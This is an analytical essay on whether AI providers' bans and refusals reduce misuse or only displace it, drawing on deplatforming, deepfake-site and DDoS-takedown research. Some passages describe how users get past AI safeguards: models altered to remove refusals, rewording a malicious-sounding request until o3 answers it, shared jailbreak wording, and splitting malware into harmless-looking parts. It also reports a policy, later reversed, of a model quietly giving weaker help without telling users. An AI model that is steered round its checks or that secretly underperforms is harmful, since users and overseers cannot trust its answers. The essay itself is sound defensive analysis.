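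*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes that a common way of removing a model's refusals leaves most of its capabilities intact. Users lose more capability by switching to models small enough to run at home. About 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Models of that size run on a good laptop but are much less capable than the best hosted ones. Larger open-weight models need expensive hardware or a company to host them, and at least one company sells access to altered models.

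Convenience seems to affect the use of altered models more than supply does. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built around these models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025 as the models became easier to install, months before the number of altered models surged. This fits Cornish and Clarke's view that whether people switch to an alternative depends partly on how much effort it takes. It also suggests that open-weight models, which some users currently avoid because they are inconvenient, are becoming easier to use.

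### Carrying on without AI

The A2Z case gives some idea of how losing AI altogether can disrupt an operation. After OpenAI cut off the operator in early June 2024, the social media accounts OpenAI had identified went silent through that summer's elections in the European Union, Britain and France. Some started posting again in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but OpenAI's models hadn't written them. People may have written the rest, or a model may have written them without leaving recognisable signs.

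OpenAI thinks an operation of that size would once have needed a large team. The operator had instead used AI at almost every stage, so a single ban stopped almost everything at once. The operator lost at least two months of posting at a politically important time, though the ban didn't end the operation for good.

An organisation that already has a large staff loses much less when a model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

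The user's reports described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and open-weight models that the staff ran themselves. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, and it isn't clear whether people or another model finished the plan. Either way, the refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. The campaign attracted little attention, but not because of the refusal. Most of the posts OpenAI could find got no response, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

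Other users finish part of their work before the provider catches them. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then, the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that doesn't depend on Claude. The group can still use the toolkit despite the ban, and Anthropic can't see how it does so.

### Three closures in the market for sexual deepfakes

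Displacement is easier to measure with sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people share so many of them in public. Between May 2025 and January 2026, three major sources of these images closed or tightened their rules.

Civitai is a site where people share image models and adapters, small add-on files that teach a model a particular style or person's appearance. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that about 15% of the site's 221,304 adapters imitated real people. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site had cited new laws and was under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

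Civitai announced the ban before it deleted the files, and its users organised an effort to save them. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Wagner and Cetinic's data. 404 Media compared their list with the volunteers' archive and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, as it reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one in ten, and the true share saved was probably higher, because 404 Media reported on one host while the volunteers were still uploading. The copies had generic names, so a casual visitor who searched for a celebrity wouldn't have found them.

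The 5,000 reappearances are files, and nobody measured how many images people made with them before or after the ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that such figures are hard to get because people download the models and use them on their own computers. Anyone who had downloaded an adapter before May 2025 could keep using it, whether or not a copy reappeared online.

The closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, allowed better measurements. The site shut down on 5 May 2025, after a company it relied on withdrew its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity on 4chan and two unnamed forums. For each forum section where people shared or requested deepfakes, they combined other pornography sections of the same forum into a comparison that had followed a similar trend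 before the closure, and used it to estimate what would have happened if the site had stayed open.

| Forum | Weekly measure | Average difference from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | Posts in the deepfake section | +737 |
| Site A | Newly active contributors there | +111 |
| Site B | Posts labelled as AI-generated | +103 |
| Site B | Newly active contributors of such posts | +11 |
| 4chan | Posts on a board for adult requests | +3,294 |

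To check whether these differences were unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the closure had affected that section instead. The deepfake section stood out more than any other in all five rows of the table. The 4chan result is the weakest because, with only ten sections there, the deepfake section could more easily have ranked first by chance. Of 1,000 opening posts sampled from the 4chan board, 86% requested sexual deepfakes. On Site B, posts labelled "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no clear change.

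Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved between sites instead of falling. Their figures are good evidence that it didn't fall on these three forums, but weaker evidence that it came from MrDeepfakes. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against such images a week before MrDeepfakes closed, so the study can't separate the effects of the two events. Activity on Site A had also started to rise in mid-March, before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules.

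MrDeepfakes was also too small to explain the increase. It had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if all its activity had moved to Site A, it would account for less than a fifth of the rise there. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and some of its viewers may have started posting elsewhere. But AI-generated images were probably becoming more common anyway, and comparing deepfakes with other kinds of pornography can't show how much they would have grown without the closure.

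It is clearer where users went after an earlier ban. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that when Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, many members went to MrDeepfakes, which had launched within a week of the ban, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro.

"Nudify" services turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. There appears to be no comparable study of what users do when one of these services closes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* points out that many of the apps attract users through advertisements on large social networks. A new app could reach a closed one's customers the same way.

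The third source was Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, added image editing in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks. New restrictions followed in January 2026, and image generation became available only to paying users.

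Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They used an AI model and human reviewers to examine about 50,000 conversations in which Grok generated an image. In roughly 1,500 of these (about 3%), Grok sexualised a real person without consent. Such images appeared throughout the study period, and nearly a quarter of the people depicted were private individuals.

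The restrictions clearly didn't end the abuse, but the study can't show how much they reduced it. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before January, and they counted conversations, while the campaign group estimated images. Users often asked for gradual changes, such as more revealing clothes. They could have been adapting to the restrictions, but without earlier data, they could equally have been making the same requests all along. The study also covers only public conversations, so it would miss anyone who had switched to a nudify service or an open-weight model.

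### How much of the work moves

The users whom providers describe as working with more than one model have usually kept some of their work with the original provider. The relay platform sent dangerous biology requests elsewhere and kept Claude for coding and editing. Stop News used ChatGPT for text and apparently went to other companies for video. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning, but the user returned to ChatGPT for help with the paperwork.

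Most projects that involve misuse consist largely of tasks that a model will do for anyone, so a user who finds one task blocked can take it to a more permissive model and still use the better model for everything else. The user loses some quality, but only on the task they move.

However, people can use several models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The dating-app studio that Anthropic caught used two other models alongside Claude, one to suggest short replies for its human workers and one to make profile pictures. It may have chosen each model because it suited the job. Similarly, one user in OpenAI's February 2026 report asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI doesn't mention an earlier refusal. Of these cases, only the relay platform provides direct evidence that someone moved a task because a model would refuse it.

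Providers are also bound to see more partial moves than complete ones, because a user who moves all their activity to an open-weight model leaves only an idle account, which looks the same as the account of someone who gave up. Partial displacement is therefore well documented, but its share of all displacement is unknown.

Users are more likely to leave a service completely when the forbidden activity is their only reason for using it. People who went to MrDeepfakes for sexual deepfakes had no other reason to stay once it closed, and the same would be true of a nudify app's users. A propaganda office or a laboratory also needs translation, editing and code, so it has a reason to keep using the best model it can reach. Its continued use gives the provider some chance of noticing which activities have moved elsewhere.

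## Does enforcement reduce harm or only hide it?

Once some forbidden activity has moved to where a provider can't detect it, a fall in recorded violations no longer shows how much harm the provider has prevented. Enforcement can have different effects on the number of violations the provider detects, the number that occur anywhere, and the harm they do, and the provider can usually count only the violations it detects.

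### Three quantities that can diverge

Suppose a provider detects 1,000 attempts at forbidden use in a month, each doing one unit of harm. After it tightens enforcement, 400 of these attempts continue as before, 300 stop, 100 continue undetected, and 200 move to another tool, where each does half a unit of harm.

| Response | Attempts before | Detected after | Occurring anywhere after | Harm after |
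|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Stop | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue undetected | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move to another tool | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 700 | 600 |

Detected violations fall by 60%, violations overall by 30%, and harm by 40%, so the provider's figures exaggerate a real benefit. The 500 attempts that stayed with the provider still do 500 units of harm. For total harm to be unchanged, the 200 attempts that moved would have to do the other 500, making each 2.5 times as harmful as before.

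Users can also reach that threshold by trying more often. If the new tool makes each attempt half as harmful, five attempts for every earlier one would more than cancel the gain. A model that never refuses and has no usage limit makes repeated attempts easier.

The example also assumes that every attempt does the same harm. Ten attempts might instead account for 900 of the 1,000 units of harm, with the other 990 sharing the remaining 100. If those ten continue while only minor attempts stop or move, detected violations still fall by 60%, but harm falls by about 4%. The displacement quotient also gives every offence equal weight, so it has the same weakness. Real enforcement may be closer to this second case, since curious users with little at stake are probably the easiest to stop.

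Nobody appears to have measured all three quantities for an AI service. The closest evidence comes from social media and from websites that sell cyberattacks, where researchers have sometimes observed what happened outside the service that took action.

### Reddit's bans, seen from Reddit and from outside

In 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing fat people that had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a smaller racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed 22,211 accounts that had posted at least five times in the first forum and 3,347 that had done so in the second. It paired each account with one of similar age, popularity score and number of posts from other forums where members of the banned forums also posted. To measure hate speech, it listed words typical of the banned forums and kept those used mainly to express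 hatred.

Relative to the matched accounts, former r/fatpeoplehate users who stayed on Reddit cut their use of those words by 91%, and former users of the racist forum who stayed cut theirs by 81%. Many others left, including about 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate accounts, which stopped posting at twice the rate of the matched accounts. Hate speech didn't rise significantly in the forums where the displaced users became more active, and copycat forums either died out or Reddit soon closed them.

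The ban worked for Reddit, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues wrote that Reddit had in a sense made these users "someone else's problem" and probably hadn't made the internet safer or less hateful. They found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, an unmoderated imitation of Reddit.

*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many users moved to Voat after Reddit banned their forum. It compared r/fatpeoplehate with GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum that Reddit banned in 2018. Of r/fatpeoplehate's users, 4% left Reddit altogether and joined Voat, while 65% stayed on Reddit and didn't join Voat. Of GreatAwakening's users, 32% left Reddit altogether for Voat, and 17% stayed without joining it.

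Monti and colleagues think the QAnon forum was part of its members' identity, whereas many people treated r/fatpeoplehate as a casual pastime. The QAnon members also rebuilt much of their old social network on Voat.

Among people whose usernames matched across Reddit and Voat, the share of toxic messages rose after the move, from 29% to 36% for r/fatpeoplehate's users and from 21% to 30% for r/GreatAwakening's. Most people posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but QAnon members who left Reddit entirely posted almost as often as before.

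These results support a more favourable view of the 2015 ban than Chandrasekharan and colleagues took. Only about a fifth of r/fatpeoplehate's users joined Voat, and those who did generally posted less. Total abuse therefore probably fell, though by less than Reddit's figures suggest. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that unusual growth on Voat after the ban came from the banned forum, and it misses anyone who went to a third site.

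### Smaller communities can be angrier

Some communities build their own sites instead of joining an existing one. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both moved to independent websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. The study compared posts from the 120 days before and after each move, allowing for existing trends.

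Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community. Average posts per member rose because casual members had dropped out, not because the ban had provoked a core group into posting more. The people who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit, and those whom the researchers could match by username posted less after moving.

The Trump community did become more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the toxic share rose by 42% immediately after the move and then slowly declined. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity. If the 42% rise applied to all posts in the Trump community, the 55% fall in posting would still have left it with about 36% fewer toxic posts. But a count of toxic posts is only a rough guide to harm, because one violent attack planned in a smaller, angrier group could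 do more harm than thousands of insults.

Facebook instead removed an organisation's leading members and left its audience in place. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six such operations, each removing several hundred people at once. Because the operations happened on different dates, depending on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, the researchers could compare audiences that had lost their leaders with audiences that hadn't yet lost them.

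The main sample contained 26,359 audience members, who saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day before the removals and nearly half an item a day less afterward. Part of the drop came from losing the leaders' own posts, but audience members also saw less hate from everyone else.

At first, the people who had viewed the most content from the removed members saw and posted more hateful material. Within two months, both their viewing and posting of it had fallen below the levels expected without the removals. An evaluation that ended after a few weeks would have recorded a backlash and missed the later improvement.

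Thomas and Wahedi worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and had no data from other platforms. They argue that the initial backlash on Facebook suggests these users had no ready alternative. The backlash is reasonable evidence about the audience but weak evidence about what the removed leaders did next.

### When an entire site disappears

Parler was a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and the site stayed offline for about six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses data from people who had agreed to let the research company Nielsen track their devices. The data cover visits to many sites, including by people who only read posts.

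Researchers compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe networks. After Parler went offline, the chance that one of its users would visit another fringe network on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 points on phones. These increases roughly offset the visits lost by Parler, and total use of fringe networks did not change significantly.

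This is the strongest evidence here that a closure can move activity without reducing it. Alternatives such as Gab and Rumble were already running, and interest in them was unusually high after the Capitol attack. The study measured only whether people visited these networks, not what they saw or did there.

The harm users do after leaving a service also depends on the rules of the service they move to. When Parler tightened its moderation, its existing users' posts became less toxic, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023). A user who moves to a service with good safeguards may do less harm than one who moves to a service with none, even if their departures look the same in the first provider's records.

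Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, was harder to replace. In September 2022, after a campaign by one of the forum's targets, the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting it from cyberattacks. Several other companies withdrew their services. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, tracked the forum, its main rival and its channels on the messaging service Telegram.

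The publicity briefly doubled traffic to Kiwi Farms. The forum then went silent for about a week in September and again in October. Many members used its Telegram channels while it was down but returned soon after it came back. Activity didn't shift significantly to the rival forum. By the end of the year, Kiwi Farms was running steadily with about half its former activity and traffic.

About 87% of the community's casual users had left, but half of its core members remained. If those core members did most of the harassing, harm may have fallen by less than half. The publicity also attracted newcomers, who became more toxic during their first few weeks.

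Sites may recover better when they have warning of a closure. According to a summary by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, the report *Bad Gateway* found that cutting off services to extremist websites worked especially well when done without warning. The organisers of r/The_Donald had time to prepare. They set up a replacement site in 2019, after Reddit restricted the forum, and most of the community didn't move there until 2020.

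### Closing services that sell attacks

Customers of attack-for-hire services resemble private AI users more than forum members do. For a few dollars a month, these services let people with little technical skill flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Like a private AI user, the customer wants the service to perform a task and doesn't need anyone else to take part.

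In December 2022, American authorities seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest services, in an operation with British and Dutch police. A second wave in May 2023 took another 13. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured visits to the sites and the number of attacks worldwide. Its attack data came partly from decoy machines that attackers try to use to amplify traffic and partly from a company that protects networks, so the study could estimate harm without relying on the services' own records.

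Just over half of the services seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. All 11 services seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. But the sites that came back had 80–90% less traffic, even though most had addresses very similar to their old ones.

Attacks worldwide fell by much less than visits to the returning sites, so judging the operation by those visits would greatly overestimate its success. The first wave reduced attacks by 20–40%, for at most about six weeks, and the second had little effect. Displacement doesn't explain all of the difference, because the worldwide total also includes attacks from services that the authorities hadn't targeted and from people who never used such services.

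An earlier operation had a similar result. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), a study of internet traffic, found that attacks fell only temporarily after the FBI took down 15 attack-for-hire sites in December 2018.

The later operation may still have had some lasting benefits that the attack counts don't measure. Some operators left the market, and users' discussions suggested that they felt less safe. Even so, the evidence for a long-term fall in attacks is weak.

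### What changes when misuse needs no audience

Much of the benefit of banning communities comes from separating people who post from those who read and respond. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that influencers received less attention online overall after they were banned. An influencer can open an account elsewhere, but posting there achieves much less if the followers don't come too. Activity in r/The_Donald and r/Incels also fell after they moved, partly because both communities became less able to attract new members.

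Unlike a forum post, working malware or a convincing scam message from a private AI chat is just as useful if nobody else uses the same model. The large reductions in forum activity are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a provider bans one person from a chatbot.

Some forms of AI misuse do depend on a group. The 4chan users who made sexual images of Taylor Swift tested prompts together, and resellers and nudify services need customers. Closing the places where these people meet could have effects more like those at Kiwi Farms. An influence operation also needs an audience, but it finds one on social media. Losing access to a chatbot therefore makes its posts harder to produce but doesn't directly reduce their reach.

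Inconvenience should discourage private users too. A much larger share of casual users than core members left Kiwi Farms, and the attack-for-hire sites lost most of their visitors even when the sites came back quickly. About 75% of the internet addresses that visited a seized attack site visited only one such site. Many customers may not have known of another site or cared enough to look for one. AI users can probably find a substitute more easily, because companies advertise rival chatbots openly.

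Users who persist after enforcement will tend to be more determined, whether or not enforcement changes anyone's attitude. This selection applies to AI as much as to forums. Forum members can also stoke one another's anger, which is less likely to matter for someone working alone. But switching to an altered model that doesn't refuse could similarly increase the harm that person does, because they may ask for things the original service would never have provided. The altered model may also be weaker and do the task badly, so harm per attempt could rise or fall.

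Recovery is usually faster for one person than for a community. Kiwi Farms needed hosting, protection from attacks, a web address and enough returning members to make the forum worth visiting. A banned AI user may need only a new account or a different service. The relay platform's operator regained access to Claude within days, about as quickly as many attack-for-hire services came back.

AI enforcement may have an advantage over those takedowns, though. Users can often replace one basic attack service with another, but keeping them off the best AI models could reduce harm on difficult tasks even if they never stop trying.

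### Is it better to watch or to ban?

Even when a ban prevents some harm, it makes the person harder to monitor. A provider that leaves an account open can see what the person asks next, look for accomplices and, in a serious case, give the police more evidence. After a ban, it has to find the person again, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI didn't discover the second account until after the attack.

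Displaced activity often goes where fewer people are watching. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* describes fringe networks as weakly regulated and poorly monitored. It cites earlier research in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab. AI users can escape monitoring more completely by running an open-weight model on a laptop.

Research on online communities tells us most about displacement that stays in public. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose r/The_Donald and r/Incels partly because both moved to public websites. If their members had scattered across private Telegram channels, they would have been much harder to study. The least visible moves could have quite different results.

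Police have sometimes tried to keep criminals where they can observe them. According to Vu and colleagues' study of attack-for-hire services, many users of the illegal online market AlphaBay moved to another market, Hansa, after AlphaBay was seized. They didn't know that the Dutch police were monitoring Hansa's server. The police could therefore observe some users better than if everyone had scattered.

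But a company that watches a user without cutting off service may help that user do harm. This objection is especially strong for AI because the model does some of the work. An answer that helps investigators learn about a malware project may also fix the malware, and the investigators may not recognise the answer's importance until later. The group in Yemen had already built its weapons simulation toolkit when Anthropic banned the group. If Anthropic had watched for longer before the ban, it could have given the group more help.

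Being able to see misuse also has little value if nobody acts on it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, far more than its investigators could have followed closely. Leaving all of those accounts open would have produced many conversations that nobody read. The company would also have monitored legitimate users more closely after flagging them by mistake.

Before the takedowns in December 2022, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake attack-for-hire sites so it could observe potential offenders without providing attacks. People who registered saw a warning about the law, and officers visited a small number of them in person. The agency revealed the scheme in March 2023, which gave customers reason to suspect that other sites might be fake.

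Vu and colleagues note that fake services run by police raise questions about entrapment and about whether the intervention itself could cause harm. Police can run a fake site without launching any attacks, but an AI provider may find it harder to observe a user without helping them. If it leaves the account open and refuses the dangerous requests, the person may still get useful help with parts of the task that look harmless.

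The case for watching an account instead of closing it is therefore strongest when investigators are already following the person, expect to learn something they can act on, and can keep the model from helping much in the meantime. Few accounts are likely to meet all three conditions. For most of the others, the possible loss of information seems a weak reason to keep serving someone who is using the model to cause harm.

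### What provider data leave out

Providers' reports can't show how much harm enforcement prevents, because they mainly describe accounts the providers caught. They leave out people who gave up before anyone noticed them and people who avoided detection. Even a detailed study of banned accounts can't show how common either response was.

Anthropic's study of malicious cyber activity, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding measures of the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

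Harm did not necessarily rise by the same amount, because the score measures how much an account should concern defenders, not whether an attack would succeed. An account can score highly for producing working malware even without evidence that anyone used it. The score also includes Claude's contribution, so accounts could have become riskier partly because the available models improved.

The accounts weren't a random sample, either. Anthropic chose them from the accounts it banned in that period because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, according to its report *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). People who left long records of serious activity may therefore be overrepresented.

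Several changes could have produced the same increase. Suppose a provider catches 300 accounts in the first half of a year, and a third are higher risk. The table shows three hypothetical ways for that share to reach 56% in the second half.

| What changes | Lower-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, for comparison | 200 | 100 | 33% |
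| Some users turn to riskier activity | 132 | 168 | 56% |
| The provider finds more of the riskier users | 200 | 255 | 56% |
| Many lower-risk users stop or leave | 78 | 100 | 56% |

In the first scenario, users have become more dangerous. In the second, the provider has become better at catching the worst users, though users themselves haven't changed. The third could be a success if the lower-risk users gave up, or displacement if they moved to another model. We can't tell from the percentage alone which explanation is right, and more than one could be true.

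Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase, but they also point out that people were asking for different kinds of help. Attempts to identify user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while phishing, which attackers often use to get into a network, fell by 8.6%. This is some evidence of a real change in behaviour, although a provider that became better at recognising activity inside a network would also catch more people doing it.

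In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya raises the opposite concern, that the study probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose rival or open-weight models to avoid its monitoring. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether the number of attackers avoiding Anthropic this way grew or shrank during the year. The study therefore can't support a firm conclusion about attackers as a whole, including its claim that the number using AI is growing.

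Anthropic could separate changes in users from changes in detection by applying one fixed set of detection rules to records from both halves of the year. That would remove the effect of improved rules, but it would still miss people who had learned to evade the rules or had left. Measuring harm would require evidence from outside the company, such as the attack records that Vu and colleagues used. Researchers would also need to identify which attacks had involved AI.

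Future figures may be even harder to compare. Anthropic is using the study's findings to improve its detection of techniques associated with high risk scores. Better detection could raise the higher-risk share of banned accounts again next year even if nobody's behaviour changes.

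## How much should a caught user be told, and when should a service act?

Explaining a refusal helps honest users follow the rule, but it also helps dishonest users get past the detector. A novelist who learns that they asked for too much technical detail in a poisoning scene can ask for less, while someone planning a poisoning can use the same explanation to disguise their request. If the service gives no reason, both have to guess, and the novelist may be worse at guessing because they have had less practice.

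Providers face a similar choice about timing. Acting at once limits the harm but shows the user which request led to detection. A delay hides this but gives the user more time to misuse the service.

### When disguising a request pays off

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other can change whatever the rule measures. For example, a school might favour applicants from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, people make a change only if passing is worth more to them than the change costs.

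Suppose an AI service gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 60. Disguising a request takes the user 1 unit of effort for every 10 points it lowers the score, and an answer is worth 3 units of effort to them.

| True score | Cost of getting down to 60 | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | Disguises the request and gets an answer |
| 85 | 2.5 | Disguises the request and gets an answer |
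| 95 | 3.5 | Doesn't bother, so the service blocks the request |

Users will disguise their requests to lower their scores by up to 30 points, so a known threshold of 60 catches only requests with a true score above 90. To catch everyone above 60, the service has to lower the threshold to 30. It will then also block honest users who score between 30 and 60 and don't disguise their requests. These users could reword their requests too, but only if they knew the rule, and they would be doing extra work to get answers the service should have given them anyway.

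The result also depends on how much effort evasion takes. If users share wording that works and halve that effort, each can lower their score by 60 points. A threshold of 60 would then catch nobody, and even a threshold of 30 would catch only users with true scores above 90. The 4chan users who tested prompts together for images of Taylor Swift were reducing one another's effort in this way.

Anthropic has made this kind of trade-off with its Fable 5 model. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks a particular hacking-related technique reported by Amazon, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic accepts that legitimate users will have requests blocked and sent to a less capable model, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It advises against using Fable models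 for professional biology research for now.

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the threshold secret isn't a robust solution, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. They looked for rules that stay accurate when people know them. In a test on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

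The method accounts for how much each change would hurt the spammer. Without its link to malware, for instance, a message no longer serves its purpose. An AI service could similarly judge what an answer would enable someone to do, because users can easily reword a request but can't remove its dangerous substance without losing what they wanted.

In the model, users know the rule and their own costs. Real chatbot users have to discover both by trying, so how much they learn depends on how the service responds.

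| Design | What an evader learns | Harm possible in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusal with a reason | Which request failed and which rule applied | Little, unless a later version succeeds |
| Partial help | Roughly which details the model withholds | Whatever the permitted parts contribute |
| Silent restriction | Nothing, until the answers seem suspiciously weak | Whatever the weakened answers contribute |
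| Delayed bans in batches | That something in a long period led to a ban | Everything the user does before the ban |
| Random checks | That a check is possible, but not when | Everything that escapes a check |
| Investigation before a ban | Nothing, until the ban | Everything the model still agrees to do |

### Explaining a refusal or helping in part

Some users can't work out why they were refused unless the service explains. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a safeguard with text they didn't write and may not have seen.

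A service can name the rule a user broke without revealing what set off the detector. It can explain the problem to honest users by saying, "This request falls under our rules on malware." Saying which phrase raised the risk score would be much more useful to an evader. But naming only the rule won't help every honest user. The person who lost an account after building a moderation bot knew which rule OpenAI had applied but still had to guess what triggered the ban.

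Partial help reduces what a user can gain by rewording a request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why OpenAI wanted an alternative to refusals. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnics. The model answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more malicious, so a user could get the full answer by changing the tone.

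OpenAI's alternative, "safe completions", focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a brief reason and suggest something else. It still refuses if the user clearly says they intend to do harm.

During training, OpenAI scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. A very helpful answer that seriously breaks the rules gets 1 × 0 = 0. A safe answer that offers useful alternatives might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. This rewards the model for helping as much as it safely can, whereas a bare refusal would score low.

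Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less severe.

This is good evidence about individual answers, but the researchers used a fixed set of prompts, so they couldn't see what people do after receiving partial help. An evader might give up, ask for the missing details or get them elsewhere. Several partial answers could also be combined into something dangerous, as OpenAI suspected with the malware developer who asked for harmless-looking components.

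A service can also make its refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the reply toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Restricting users without telling them

A service could instead give a suspected user worse answers without telling them. The service has detected this user but not visibly caught them, so they have nothing obvious to evade.

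In June 2026, Anthropic briefly tried limiting Claude's help without telling users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic's description of the model and its safeguards. According to the card, Anthropic would make Claude less effective when users asked for help developing advanced language models, and would not notify them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, came with a visible notice (Fortune, 2026).

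Researchers objected, and by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, and that very few people would be wrongly affected. Under the new policy, Claude would send flagged requests to a weaker model and tell the user each time.

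Anthropic's reasoning fits the risk-score example. If evaders don't know that a rule exists, the service can catch them without lowering its threshold to 30, which spares honest users who score between 30 and 60. This works only until people notice, and Anthropic had announced the practice in its system card, so anyone it was aimed at could have compared Claude's answers with another model's.

The honest users it did affect would have been worse off than if Claude had refused. They might have spent days on a deliberately weakened answer, believing it was the best Claude could do. They also couldn't have appealed a restriction they didn't know about. Anthropic changed the policy too soon for anyone to learn whether silence would have stopped anyone.

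### Waiting to ban users together

Online game companies sometimes collect evidence against cheaters over weeks and then ban many of them on the same day. If a company banned each player as soon as it detected them, the people who make cheating software could quickly work out which version had failed. They learn much less from a mass ban, because the company could have detected the players at any time since the previous mass ban.

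Delaying bans can allow many more violations. If a service detects users at an even rate but bans them only once a month, they keep access for an average of 15 days after detection. At five violations a day, that is an average of 75 violations per user. In a game, the harm is mostly spoiled matches, but an AI service would be helping with the misuse itself.

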